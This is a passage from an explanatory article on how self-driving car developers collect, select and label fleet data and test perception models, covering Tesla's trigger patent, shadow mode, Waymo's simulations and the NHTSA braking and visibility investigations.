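Most public evidence that companies work on perception contracts comes from aviation. Boeing helped fund both the lane-keeping work of Hsieh and colleagues and the quadcopter work of Sun and colleagues. Four Boeing employees also co-wrote *Challenges in rebooting autonomy with deep learned perception* (Abraham, Mayne and colleagues, 2022) with Mitra's group, for the industry track of an embedded-software conference. These research collaborations don't establish that any aircraft flies with a perception contract.

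Carmakers may well have internal limits on distance error or detection range, since someone has to decide when the car brakes, but they would have little reason to publish them. In public they mostly describe scenario testing. In slides from 2019, NVIDIA described a nightly set of simulated tests, with examples from Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme. The weather, the time of day and the behaviour of other road users are identical in every run. Tesla's unit tests, built from old mistakes, and Waymo's simulation stage before release are similar.

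Unlike contracts, scenario tests run the whole system, so they can catch problems nobody thought to write a limit for. They are also much easier to build for a busy street, where a contract would have to cover dozens of objects at once. But each test checks only one situation at one speed. A car that passes at 15 m/s may have stopped with metres to spare or only just in time. Unless engineers record the distance error as well as the outcome, they won't find out which until a planner update makes the car drive at 18 m/s.

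## Choosing which moments the cars send back

A car usually can't detect when it breaks its perception contract, because it has only its own estimates to go on. It also can't send all its video back for checking, because eight cameras produce far more than a private car can upload over Wi-Fi or a mobile connection. So the car has to select which moments to keep, using whatever signs of trouble it can compute while driving. A failure that sets off no trigger never reaches the engineers, so the loop can't repair it.

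### A trigger classifier, step by step

*System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla filed in 2019 and the European Patent Office granted in 2025, describes one kind of trigger in detail. Its main example is a tunnel exit, which the driving network may have difficulty identifying. A patent describes a design, so it doesn't prove that Tesla's cars work exactly this way.

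Engineers start with a small set of images (100, 500 or 1,000 in the patent's examples), some with tunnel exits and some without. They run these images through an offline copy of the neural network that the cars already use. Each layer of the network turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers. The engineers save the list from an intermediate layer instead of the final output because it contains more information about the image. In one of the patent's examples, the intermediate list has 64 numbers and the final output has 32.

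They then train a small classifier on the saved lists. The simplest version computes a score s = w·z + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and z is the list from the intermediate layer. Scores run from −1 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.7 counts as a likely tunnel exit. Engineers can train versions on several layers and keep the most accurate, or one that needs less computation and is accurate enough.

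The classifier can learn from so few examples because the big network has already learned, from much more data, to pick out useful features of a street. It also adds little computation, because the car was already computing those features. If z has 1,024 numbers, scoring an image takes about a thousand extra multiplications. To find small things such as animals or shopping carts, the car can apply the classifier at many positions across the image.

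The car keeps a clip only if it scores high and passes the trigger's other filters, such as the place, type of road, time of day, or whether the driving software recently disengaged. One filter allows at most one capture every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving, so that a car in a city with many tunnels doesn't keep sending similar clips. Another keeps only the highest-scoring clip from the same location within ten minutes. The car sends the clips that pass to a server, along with the score, speed, steering angle, location, and versions of the network and trigger.

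Tesla can send a trigger to its cars over the air as a small file, so engineers can collect a new kind of data without the risk of changing the driving software. Karpathy gives the example of a cobblestone trigger that starts gathering images within minutes. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 at a time, rotating through them or switching on a tunnel classifier when the map shows a tunnel ahead.

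The classifier works only with the network that engineers trained it on, because retraining the network changes what the numbers in z mean. Every perception update therefore needs a new set of triggers. Retraining them from the saved examples takes little compute, but the new trigger won't pick exactly the same moments as the old one, which makes it harder to compare a fleet's data across updates. If the fleet sends a third fewer tunnel exits after a release, the drop might come entirely from the new trigger. Engineers could check by running both versions of the trigger over the same stored recordings.

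### Kinds of trigger

Judging by public accounts, Tesla's 221 hand-written triggers from 2021 were mostly simpler than this. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the set took four months to develop. It included checks for cameras that disagreed with each other or with the radar, and for special scenes such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top. Dynamically Typed suggests adding a trigger for unlit traffic lights carried on the back of a truck.

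*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) sorts triggers by what they compare the current moment with. The simplest are rule-based and apply a logical condition to raw signals. The crash recorder in an ordinary car works this way, saving data when the readings pass a threshold. A fleet might use "braking harder than 5 m/s²". Language models can now write such rules from a plain description, so a list of 221 should no longer take four months, but a person or a model still has to think of the cases to look for, such as a truck carrying traffic lights.

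Semantic triggers, such as the tunnel-exit classifier, detect a recognisable thing or scene. Other semantic triggers use models that compare text with images, so an engineer can type "mattress on the motorway" and retrieve the closest images.

Error-based triggers respond to a mismatch between two things that should agree, such as two sensors, two models, or the software's plan and the actions of a driver who has just taken over. They can also compare an estimate with a later one. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s estimates that a stationary obstacle is 33 metres ahead, and one second later estimates 13 metres. The car has travelled 15 metres, so the earlier distance must have been about 28 metres, and the first estimate was 18 percent too long. If the contract allows 10 percent error, the car can detect this violation by itself, a second after making the estimate. This check assumes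 that the closer estimate is more accurate, which is usually true.

Error-based triggers don't need a list of unusual objects, so they can fire on something nobody anticipated. But they can also fire on unimportant moments, because drivers take over for many reasons, such as impatience or a missed turning, and sensors can disagree for mundane reasons too.

Dataset-specific triggers compare the moment with the data the developer already has. A snowy tunnel exit adds more to a dataset with 40 of them than to one with 50,000. Reis and colleagues point out that most novelty detectors don't keep this comparison up to date, because they learn what is normal from a training set and then stay fixed while the cars drive. The thousandth snowy tunnel looks as new as the first until engineers retrain and redeploy the detector.

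Their alternative keeps a running estimate of the collected dataset, θ̂, and a target, θ*, that describes what the dataset should contain. For each moment, the car computes ψ = V(θ̂, θ*, z), the amount by which adding this sample would narrow the gap between the two. If ψ is high enough, the car keeps the sample and updates θ̂. They did not test the framework on real cars. A large fleet would also need some way to share θ̂ between cars. Otherwise, on the first day of snow, a million cars would each send back the same kind of new data.

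Selection can also happen after the drive. Waymo's Critic, the model that grades its driving, searches the logs for poor driving. A model on a server can be much larger than one that has to run in a car, and engineers can run an improved version over old logs, whereas a new in-car trigger only catches moments that occur after it is installed. However, the company must first transfer the recordings from the cars, which is plausible for about 4,000 company-owned robotaxis but impractical for millions of private cars. The Critic also misses some poor driving, and cameras on school buses recorded many of the occasions when Waymo's cars passed a stopped bus.

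### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a fleet records 10 million ten-second clips, and 10 of them show an event that engineers want, such as a mattress falling off a van. Someone who drives an hour a day would see this event about once in eight years. Even a trigger that catches half of the events and fires by mistake on only one in 10,000 of the other clips would return 5 events and about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one returned clip in 200 would show the event.

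One person could check those clips in a working day, at 30 seconds each. But a million cars driving an hour a day record 10 million clips every 40 minutes. In a full day the trigger returns 180 events and 36,000 false alarms, which take 300 hours to check. Lowering the threshold might catch 90 percent of the events but raise the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 clips. That would produce 360,000 false alarms a day, all using the owners' bandwidth.

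The usual remedy is a second filter on the server. Karpathy's patent describes a highly accurate model, or a person, that confirms each clip. If the server model keeps 90 percent of the real events and removes 99 percent of the false alarms, 162 events and 360 false alarms remain, so nearly a third of the clips are real. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but a shadow that causes a false alarm in the car may well cause one on the server too.

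False alarms have some value because a clip wrongly flagged as a falling mattress is a good training example of what to ignore. Missed events are more worrying. If the trigger misses half of them at random, the developer can wait another day and get 180 more. But waiting won't help if it misses every mattress that falls at night, and the collected clips won't reveal the problem because they contain only what the trigger caught.

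Engineers could estimate the number of misses with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the classifier catches 180 mattresses in a day, a hard-braking rule catches 90, and 45 are in both sets. If the two triggers work independently, the true number is about 180 × 90 / 45 = 360, so the classifier catches half. A second classifier that reads the same network would be a poor substitute for the braking rule, because the two classifiers would tend to catch the same easy cases. If the second classifier also caught 90 mattresses but 80 were in both sets, the estimate would fall to about 200, and the first classifier would appear to catch almost 90 percent when it still catches only half.

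Fleet size is therefore a poor guide to coverage. Tesla has posted that its fleet drives half a million miles, a driver's lifetime total, every 3.5 minutes, and that as a result FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". Tesla's argument is missing a step, because a car must first recognise the strange scenario as worth sending. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, included the post in a list of claims it asked Tesla to justify in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

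### What a network can't flag in itself

The trigger classifier depends on the image only through z. If a grey car in fog and an empty foggy road produce nearly the same z, they get nearly the same score, and no choice of w and b will separate them. The trigger then fails to flag the moments when perception misses the car.

Tesla's overgrown stop signs were an easier case. The box around the sign flickered, so the network was registering something, and a classifier built on the network could find more of these signs. This kind of trigger should work best on things the network nearly gets right and worst on things it doesn't register at all. Unfortunately, those are the cases where the planner has no information, whereas it has at least some when a box flickers.

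Reading an earlier layer of the network helps somewhat, because early layers preserve more of the raw image. The patent also lets the server overrule the classifier when enough cars have flagged the same place. The server can then have every nearby car send images regardless of its classifier's score, since a classifier trained on a few hundred examples may fail from some angles. This works for a hidden sign, which stays in place for months, and might even work for low sun, which returns to the same stretch of road at about the same hour for weeks, but it does little for fog or a pedestrian.

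### The investigation into glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a similar failure since 17 October 2024. The investigation began with four crashes in which Tesla's FSD was driving in reduced visibility, and it now covers nine, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

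This system alerts drivers and doesn't collect training data, so the case is only indirect evidence about triggers. But it does much the same job, with a classifier that processes camera data and acts when a score passes a threshold. It is not public whether the classifier uses the driving network's own features, as the patent's triggers do.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, published in March 2026, found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in all of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. So perception and the check on perception failed together, as one would expect if both depended on the same poor signal.

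The blind spot is probably not the whole explanation, though. Glare can erase a car from an image, and then no classifier can find it. Detecting that the image is washed out should be easier, because the evidence is in the picture. If the system fails to do so, the cause could be too few training examples, or a threshold set high to avoid bothering drivers, since most glare passes without incident. In its July letter, NHTSA asks about both possibilities, requesting the number of fog, glare and dust examples in Tesla's datasets, the thresholds, the counts of true and false alarms, and a description of any conditions the system cannot recognise. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

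Tesla has already gone through the loop once on this problem. It began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It might not have prevented those 3, and the sample is small and made up of cases that the earlier system had failed. Even so, an update developed after the fact would have left two thirds of the known cases unchanged, which is a discouraging result for one pass through the loop.

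A trigger based on disagreement between camera and radar is the obvious candidate for finding the problem earlier, from near misses. Fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras. Tesla stopped using forward radar in its new cars in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Electrek quotes Elon Musk's defence that adding radar made the combined signal noisier. That may be a good reason not to steer by radar, but it is a weaker reason not to use it as a trigger, where a false reading would only cause an unnecessary upload. The document in the headline is an internal Tesla file that NHTSA has asked about. The title is not enough to show that Tesla knew cameras alone fell short, though Electrek treats it as near-proof.

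Comparing two cameras helps less when they face the same sun, because they are likely to fail together. Driver takeovers depend on the driver noticing the problem, and the circumstances of the nine crashes led NHTSA to suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had overwhelmed the software. A crash detector works, but only after the crash has happened. A better candidate would be a rule that fires when a vehicle in the car's own lane first appears at very short range without having cut in. The rule doesn't have to detect glare, only that something large should have been visible sooner. Tesla may well have such a trigger, but it hasn't said publicly whether it does.

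The investigation is at the engineering analysis stage, which Electrek describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. It covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. By early December, the agency had announced neither a recall nor a closure.

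### Working back to the rate on the road

Developers use triggers to over-represent rare scenes in the training data, because ten falling mattresses among 10 million ordinary clips would have little effect on a model. Too much over-representation can cause false alarms. A detector trained mostly on trees with stop signs behind them may start detecting signs in foliage where there are none, and the car will brake for them. Adding these false alarms to the training data as counterexamples helps, and so does mixing in ordinary driving. Karpathy's patent allows a second threshold, at −0.5, so that cars also return clips in which the classifier is confident that the object is absent. Collecting more rare examples is better than copying existing ones, which Reis and colleagues warn can make the model worse.

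Measurement is different because a contract requires the rate at which perception fails on the road, and the rate in the collected clips can be much higher. Suppose 1 percent of all clips are foggy, and the cars send 10 percent of the foggy clips and 0.1 percent of the clear ones. Out of 10 million clips, the developer receives 10,000 foggy and 9,900 clear. If perception breaks its contract in 4 percent of the foggy clips and 0.2 percent of the clear ones, the failure rate in the collection is 2.1 percent, about nine times the 0.24 percent rate on the road.

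The developer can correct the rate by weighting each clip by one over the probability that the car would send it. A foggy clip then counts 10 times and a clear one 1,000 times, which brings the weighted rate back to 0.24 percent. The developer has to know those probabilities for each version of each trigger, including the effect of the 30-minute limit and every other filter. Storing the score and the version numbers with the clip, as the patent proposes, provides part of this information.

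The cars must also have chosen at random among the foggy clips. Error-based triggers deliberately break this assumption by picking the foggy clips where something went wrong. And if a trigger can never fire on some kind of failure, clips of that failure have zero probability of being sent back, so there are none to weight, and the estimate omits the failure without any sign that something is missing.

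Random sampling fixes much of this. Each car keeps a clip with a fixed chance, say 1 in 100,000, regardless of the triggers and their filters. Somebody still has to measure the true state in those clips to check perception against it. A million cars driving an hour a day would send 3,600 such clips daily. If perception stayed within its contract in all of them, the developer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 clip in 1,200 contains a violation. After a month without a violation, that bound would fall to about 1 in 36,000, provided that the software hadn't changed in the meantime. Random sampling will almost never return a falling mattress, so it can't replace the triggers, but it can properly estimate the common failures and occasionally find one that no trigger was designed to catch.

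Even random selection only covers cars that send data. Some owners will not agree to share it, and some cars rarely connect. According to a 2026 letter from the office of US Senator Markey, Tesla's crash figures have a more serious gap. Tesla's automatic reporting receives nothing when a crash destroys the car's communication system, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Weighting can't recover those clips, so the developer has to find the crashes through police reports, news stories or the wreck itself.

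## Testing a new model silently in shadow mode

Before a retrained model controls a car, the developer can run it across the fleet in shadow mode. The retrained model receives the same live sensor data as the model that is driving, but the car doesn't act on its estimates. Software compares these estimates with a reference, and a disagreement serves as an error-based trigger.

The hard part of shadow mode is finding a good reference to compare the new model with. According to TechTalks, in 2021 Tesla compared its camera-only network with the network already in use, the radar and the driver's behaviour. All of these can be wrong. The old network may share the new one's blind spots, so the two can agree on a wrong answer. Radar measures distance and speed directly, but it can mistake a bridge over the road for an obstacle. If the driver keeps going, that is decent evidence that the road was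 clear, unless the driver was distracted.

For some questions there is a better reference, because the answer arrives a few seconds later.

### Predicting when a car will cut in

Karpathy gave an example of this in a 2019 talk, transcribed as *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. Tesla wanted a network to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. The engineers had the fleet send clips in which another car had moved into the recording car's lane, instead of writing rules about indicators and sideways movement. Software rewound each clip and labelled the earlier frames with what came next, for example that a car would cut in 1.3 seconds later. This produced about half a million images without hand labelling.

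Tesla then ran the trained network in shadow mode. Each time it predicted a cut-in, the software checked whether one happened. In one clip from the talk, a car ahead on the right drifted towards the lane line and the network predicted a cut-in, but the car stayed in its lane. The fleet sent back false alarms like this already labelled, along with the cut-ins the network had missed. The team retrained the network and repeated the process several times. Once they were happy with the balance between false alarms and misses, they would "flip a bit" and let the network influence the driving.

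Suppose the fleet records 10,000 real cut-ins in one week, and the candidate predicts 9,500, of which 9,000 happen. Its recall, the share of real events that it predicts, is 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its predictions that come true, is about 95 percent. Engineers can raise one and lower the other by changing how confident the network must be before it predicts a cut-in. Shadow mode can measure both at any confidence threshold, but it can't determine which threshold is best, because that depends on how bad it is to slow down unnecessarily on a motorway compared with reacting late.

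Even these counts depend partly on how the car was being driven. If the car had acted on the false prediction in Karpathy's clip, it would have slowed down and opened a larger gap. The other driver might then have moved into it, making the prediction true.

### A late detection that looks harmless

The problem is more serious when braking depends on a detection. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a van stopped in its lane. The current model detects the van at 62.5 metres. After a half-second delay, the car brakes gently at 2.25 m/s² and stops 5 metres short of the van.

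The candidate, running in shadow mode, detects the van only at 25 metres. By then the car has slowed to 34 km/h and could stop within about 12 metres, even with the same delay. The recording therefore shows a late detection that still left enough room to stop, on a drive that ended safely.

If the candidate had been in control, the car would still have been travelling at 54 km/h when it was 25 metres from the van. Even braking at 6 m/s², it would have hit the van at about 14 km/h. For the last five metres, it would have been closer to the van than in any recorded frame.

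Engineers can and should do this calculation from the log, but it assumes that the candidate detects the van at 25 metres regardless of speed. A network that combines frames over time may instead need a certain amount of video, and one recorded approach is consistent with both explanations. In the recording, the car was slowing down and took 2.95 seconds to get from 62.5 to 25 metres. If the network needed those 2.95 seconds of video, a car travelling at a constant 15 m/s would be about 18 metres from the van at detection and would hit it at 35 km/h.

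Shadow mode can therefore estimate how often the candidate is wrong, and how often it meets the perception contract, in the situations that the current driver reaches. If the candidate were driving, its mistakes could take the car into other situations.

A large fleet reduces this problem. If people are driving, some of them brake late, so other cars will have been 25 metres away at 54 km/h. Engineers can group the shadow results by distance and speed instead of by the outcome of each drive, then check whether the candidate is accurate at the distances and speeds it would reach. This should work better with customers' cars than with robotaxis that all run the same planner. The groups closest to a collision will still have the fewest examples, and clips in which the human driver swerved don't show the view from a car that kept going.

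### Simulating what would have happened

Replaying old recordings through a new model has the same weakness, and it also leaves out other drivers' reactions, which is Waymo's main objection to it. If a vehicle cuts across three lanes of a freeway and the new software brakes harder than the old software did, the car behind the self-driving car will continue at its recorded speed in the replay and may drive straight through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the car behind brakes too. Waymo also favors simulation because it can test rare events before its cars encounter them, and because it makes reinforcement learning possible. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and seeing the results, which a fixed recording can't provide.

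*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a method between replay and full simulation. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over. After a takeover, Waymo wanted to know whether the software would have hit anything if the operator had not intervened.

The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data and computes where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. Software then checks whether that path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If it does, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checks again.

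The second check matters because the first can produce collisions that wouldn't have happened. Schwall and colleagues describe a Waymo that starts slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never brakes. If the simulated Waymo keeps slowing while the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, the two collide in the simulation, though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

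More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Waymo counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, over a distance that included 65,000 miles with no operator. Counting only the real ones would have left out more than half of the contacts Waymo expected its software to have had.

Schwall and colleagues call these simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their model gives each simulated person a single fixed response, although real reaction times vary enough to determine whether two cars collide. They also expect that better models could change some outcomes.

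The method has two other weaknesses. Waymo simulates a human reaction only when the recorded paths overlap, so the reactions mostly remove collisions from the count. The method could miss a collision in which the other driver would have reacted badly to something the software did. The sensor data was also recorded from the path the car actually drove. If the operator brakes at 3 m/s² and the simulated car doesn't, the real and simulated cars are 6 metres apart after two seconds and 24 metres after four. The recorded images then show the street from the wrong place, so the method tests the planner better than it tests perception.

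Waymo ran these simulations with the software that was in the car at the time. Schwall and colleagues explain that using the latest version could be misleading, because that version had already benefited from the same takeovers. Likewise, in any data engine, engineers can use a clip that helped repair a model to check that the repair worked on that clip, but not to estimate how often the new model will fail.

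### Tesla drops the radar

Tesla's best-known use of shadow mode came in 2021, when it dropped radar and relied on cameras alone. Its cars had been braking for things that weren't in the way, and Karpathy blamed much of this on radar. According to *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on his talk at the CVPR conference that year, radar reflections from bridges caused false slowdowns, and when a car ahead braked very hard, the radar repeatedly lost track of it, which made the Tesla's own braking uneven.

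About 20 people worked on the project. They trained a first network to estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from video. They then took it through the seven shadow rounds, which produced the million clips and six billion labelled objects described earlier, about 1.5 petabytes of data.

According to TechTalks, Karpathy said the new network was a hundred times better than the radar. Dynamically Typed reports that the camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the combined one, but gives no figures for the gain.

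One of his examples was a stationary trailer, which the old system picked up at 110 metres and the new one first reacted to at 180. At 75 mph (121 km/h), ignoring any delay, a car needs to brake at about 5.1 m/s² to stop in 110 metres and 3.1 m/s² to stop in 180. Users in a forum thread, *Elon tweets "pure vision" will solve phantom braking*, noticed that the camera's distance estimate flickered too, and one put the start of steady tracking at about 145 metres. Braking from there would take 3.9 m/s², which is still less than with radar. However, this is only one example, and Tesla chose to show it.

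The old system was also a weak baseline. Karpathy acknowledged in the talk that Tesla could have tuned the radar software to lose track of vehicles less often, but he considered that software "not really barking up the right tree". So Tesla compared a camera network that had been through seven rounds of improvement with a radar system it had stopped trying to improve. The result supports replacing the old system with the new one, but it doesn't show whether adding equally well-developed radar to the camera network would make it better.

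Better overall precision and recall don't guarantee less false braking. Suppose the old system makes 1,000 detections an hour, of which 10 are false, and one false detection in 1,000 makes the car brake. The car then brakes for nothing once every 100 hours. The new system makes 8 false detections in 1,000 an hour, which raises precision from 99.0 to 99.2 percent. But if one in 100 of these makes the car brake, because more of them appear in the car's lane or last longer, the car brakes for nothing every 12.5 hours. So engineers would have to count false braking separately.

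Tesla did this work before release, but the cars on the road had not yet driven far with the new system. According to *Tesla Vision*, they had covered 15 million miles, only 1.7 million of them on Autopilot. The notes give the old system's crash rate as one in 5 million miles and list the new system's as not available. If the old rate is for Autopilot, a new system with the same rate would have had a 71 percent chance of driving 1.7 million miles without a crash. Tesla would have needed about 15 million Autopilot miles without a crash to be 95 percent confident that the new system's rate was no higher.

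Electrek reported that in the first Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar, delivered from May 2021, Tesla initially limited Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, to 75 mph and increased the minimum following distance. Both were sensible precautions in case perception was weaker, but they meant that the released planner differed from the one that had been driving during the shadow rounds.

Tesla lost some safety ratings because of the change. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from cars built after 27 April, and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its own top award. NHTSA removed the check marks on its website for features such as automatic emergency braking.

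### The inquiry into unexpected braking

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into what owners called phantom braking, in which a car slows suddenly with nothing in its way. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) cites 354 complaints over the previous nine months about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, a population estimated at 416,000 vehicles. That period began at about the time Tesla delivered its first cars without radar. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for information, it had 758 reports.

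Drivers and safety experts quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database believed the cars had begun to behave erratically after the sensor change. Several owners said their cars seemed too sensitive to trucks in the opposite lane, and one described a drop from 50 mph to nearly zero. Phil Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the threshold developers had set for deciding whether something is really there. Tesla's engineers had to make the same choice with the cut-in network, balancing false alarms against misses.

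In July 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the speed and deceleration in each of 148 clips that an earlier analysis had classified as false slowdowns (*Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024). NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, after more than four years, without requiring any action from Tesla.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 695,000 cars. The agency received 1,182 reports from owners, and Tesla had 25,731. With duplicates removed, the total was 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars. Nobody reported a crash or an injury. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², firm enough to alarm a driver following closely.

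NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard" and the fall in reports, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

Nothing published shows that the sensor change caused the complaints. NHTSA comes closest, saying that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. That is evidence about timing, and the agency doesn't elaborate. The shadows are a further hint, since a camera can mistake a shadow for an object and radar can't. But the older system also used cameras, and Karpathy argued for removing radar on the grounds that the older system also braked when nothing was in the way.

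The timing of the complaints is also hard to interpret. NHTSA dates the rise to November 2021, about six months after the first deliveries without radar. It notes that complaints coincided with public events, including a Tesla recall, media coverage and the opening of the investigation itself. Publicity can prompt owners to report something they had put up with for months. In February and March 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at unexpected braking. If these explain the later fall in reports, software could fix the problem, but we still wouldn't know whether removing radar had caused it.

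Shadow mode should be good at finding false obstacle detections. If the candidate detects an obstacle but the driver passes through the spot without slowing down or hitting anything, the detection was false, and no simulation is needed to show it. So the limits of open-loop testing don't explain why owners of the new cars experienced so much false braking. Tesla may have found the errors and judged them acceptable, or they may have been too rare in the data it collected. A brief false detection may also have had more effect once the planner was acting on it. Tesla hasn't published its shadow-mode counts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

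A fairly simple comparison could have tested whether the sensor change was responsible. The cars under investigation included some built before 27 April 2021, presumably with radar, and others built later without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for every car's build date and software version. Comparing the two groups' complaints per mile over the months before Tesla moved any older cars to the camera-only software would have largely controlled for publicity, because owners in both groups read the same news. The closing document gives no such rates. The newer cars that NHTSA chose for comparison, from model years 2023 and 2024, can't be used for this test because Tesla had already stopped fitting radar to those models.

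## Labelling the clips and retraining the model

A clip that a trigger sends back shows a problem but not the right answer. The cut-in clips were an exception, because the next few seconds showed whether the other car had moved over. For most perception tasks, the developer has to label the clips with the right answer, such as a box around each object in each frame, with its type and distance. The new model also learns any mistakes in the labels.

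### How an offline labeller works

An offline labelling model can be much more accurate when it is larger. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with 41 million and 3.2 million parameters on a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle. The larger detector took 130 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 54 km/h travels about two metres, while the smaller one took 5 milliseconds. On the same test images, the larger detector scored 45 for detecting people and the smaller one scored 17.

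These scores are average precision (AP), the usual measure for detectors. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps a labelled box by at least a set amount, often half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. AP averages precision over all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The offline model can also use later frames, as with the hidden stop sign. It links the detections of one object into a track. If the object is stationary, the model uses its position in the clearest frames and the car's own motion to calculate where the object was in earlier frames. Pedestrians move, so the model fits a path through their positions before and after a van hid them.

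This step requires accurate motion data. An error of half a degree in the car's estimated heading shifts a label about half a metre sideways at 60 metres, which is most of the width of a stop sign. The shift is largest in frames where the object is far away, and the planner needs those frames to brake gently.

Another sensor can provide a reference for the labels. Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, gives Waymo's labelling models distances that a camera can only infer. A company whose customers' cars have only cameras can put lidar on a few test cars, but it will have reference distances only for the places those cars have visited, not for the clips its triggers collect.

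People then check the results. Electrek's *Tesla releases new footage of auto labeling tool for its self-driving effort* reported in 2021 that Tesla had hired thousands of labellers, and quoted Karpathy describing the models that feed the auto-labellers as "too raw to run in the car". But at five seconds a label, checking the six billion objects in Tesla's 2021 dataset once would take one person about 4,200 working years. Abbaspour and colleagues say review is slow because labelling models make unpredictable errors, so a reviewer can't go straight to the bad labels. Their pipeline uses separate image models to look for suspect labels.

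*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recommends human labels for rare or safety-critical scenes and automatic labels for common ones. This seems right, but it requires identifying the rare scenes first.

### How labels go wrong, and what the metrics show

Suppose a labelling model and a new model trained on its labels both learned from the same early data, which had few pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, the labeller misses 50, all at dusk. The new model detects 940 of the other 950 and none of the 50. If the labeller also labelled the test set, the 50 it missed aren't counted, so measured recall is 98.9 percent, while true recall is 94 percent.

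Suppose a better model also detects 30 of the missing 50. Those 30 people have no labels, so measured recall doesn't change and the detections count as false alarms. If each model also makes 20 real false detections, measured precision falls from 97.9 to 94.9 percent. An engineer relying on these numbers would reject the better model. To prevent this, people can label the test set without first seeing the machine's boxes, and someone can check a sample of the "false alarms".

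Waymo researchers have measured how much accuracy a detector loses on unusual objects when it is trained mostly on automatic labels. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) kept the human labels for a tenth of the training recordings in a public Waymo dataset, trained a strong offline model on that tenth, and used it to label the rest. For ordinary vehicles, a detector trained on the combined labels matched one trained entirely on human labels. For vehicles over 7 metres long, it scored 43.6, compared with 60.2 for the detector trained on human labels. Fewer than 4 percent of the vehicles were that long, so the 17-point loss hardly changed the overall score.

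Labelling rules need to be consistent. If a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian, one team may draw a box around the visible half and another around the whole person. The two boxes have an intersection over union of 0.5, so the same detection can pass or fail depending on who labelled the frame. Teams also need a rule for pedestrians who are completely hidden, because labelling them may teach the model to detect pedestrians behind vans when nobody is there.

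The labelling rules also need to specify which point on a vehicle distances are measured to. The middle of a 4.6-metre car is 2.3 metres farther away than its rear bumper. If the bumper is 26.25 metres away and the labels use the middle, even a model that matches the labels perfectly overestimates the gap by 9 percent, nearly all of the 10 percent error allowed by the earlier braking contract. For a 12-metre truck the overestimate is 23 percent. This error doesn't lower AP, because the test labels follow the same rule.

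Signs that labellers are following different rules include a score that stops improving however much data engineers add, confusion between two classes such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and results that change suddenly when a new labelling contractor starts. The quickest check is to have two teams label the same frames and measure how often they agree, since a model can't reliably do better than that.

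A developer can also let a model label its own training data. Suppose the threshold for a label is 50 percent confidence, and the model gives one sign 60 percent and another 40. The first becomes a full label and the second becomes background. After retraining, the model might give them 90 and 10 percent. It is now more certain about both, but it has gained no information about which objects are signs, so its training error falls while its recall on human labels stays the same. The labels therefore have to draw on information that the model being trained doesn't have, whether from later frames, another sensor or a person.

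People aren't a perfect reference either, as when a human operator wrongly answered a Waymo car's question about a school bus.

### How much weight the rare cases get

The engineers have 10,000 new clips of half-hidden signs and millions of ordinary clips, and they have to decide how often to use each kind in training. Using the new clips too often causes the false alarms described earlier.

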